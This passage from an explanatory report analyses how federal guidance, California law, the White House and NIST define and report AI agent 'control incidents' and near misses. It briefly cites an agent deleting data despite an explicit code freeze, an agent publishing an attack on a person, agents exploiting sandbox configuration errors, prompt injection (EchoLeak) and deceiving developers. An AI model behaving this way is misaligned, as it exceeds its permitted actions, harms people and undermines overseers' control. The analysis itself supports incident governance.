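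Other incidents are easy to sort by the same rule. The Replit deletion was probably a control incident, because the agent broke an explicit freeze. EchoLeak was not, because the agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed. The espionage campaign was also not one, because the operators directed it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, considers Anthropic's visa applications a close match. The case of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is harder to classify, because its operator denied ordering the post but had told the agent to respond without asking, which could count as a general instruction.

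In effect, the agencies combine two of the independent fields: whose instruction the agent followed and which control it compromised. They leave severity scoring to future work, and "significant" has no exact threshold. To avoid the label, a developer might also look for an injected instruction. Investigators would need the agent's full input to determine whether an injection caused the action.

The voluntary guidance contains ten practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting, and is meant above all for long tasks with little supervision. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) notes that it is especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, which fits OpenAI's test well. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the guidance the government's most detailed on cybersecurity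 for AI test sandboxes. Several practices address weaknesses from the 2026 incidents. Under these practices, developers should state the scope of each task, restrict agents to the intended communication channels and expect them to frequently find and exploit configuration errors.

The agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to Hoefer, the guidance sets up channels for sharing such cases with the government. California's law, by contrast, covers events without actual harm only in its clause on deception.

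Hoefer reports that the White House task force, after demanding immediate disclosure in October, put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a separate process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Michael was still designing the process in early November. The task force's scope is broader than the guidance's and includes jailbreaks, so it could cover EchoLeak or the espionage campaign. Although it sounds mandatory, the demand for disclosure is a White House statement, not a statute with a defined trigger and penalty like those of the states.

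NIST is also working on the wider category. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide the work. For now, one federal document uses a narrow category that separates instructed from uninstructed actions, and another puts both in the same category.

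Better reports may also be riskier for the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Under the Justice Department's memorandum, missing records can now count against a company too. Companies therefore have reason to keep good logs and to choose their labels carefully. "Misconfiguration" sounds less serious than "deception of the developer", and under California's law only the second could require a report when nobody has been hurt.
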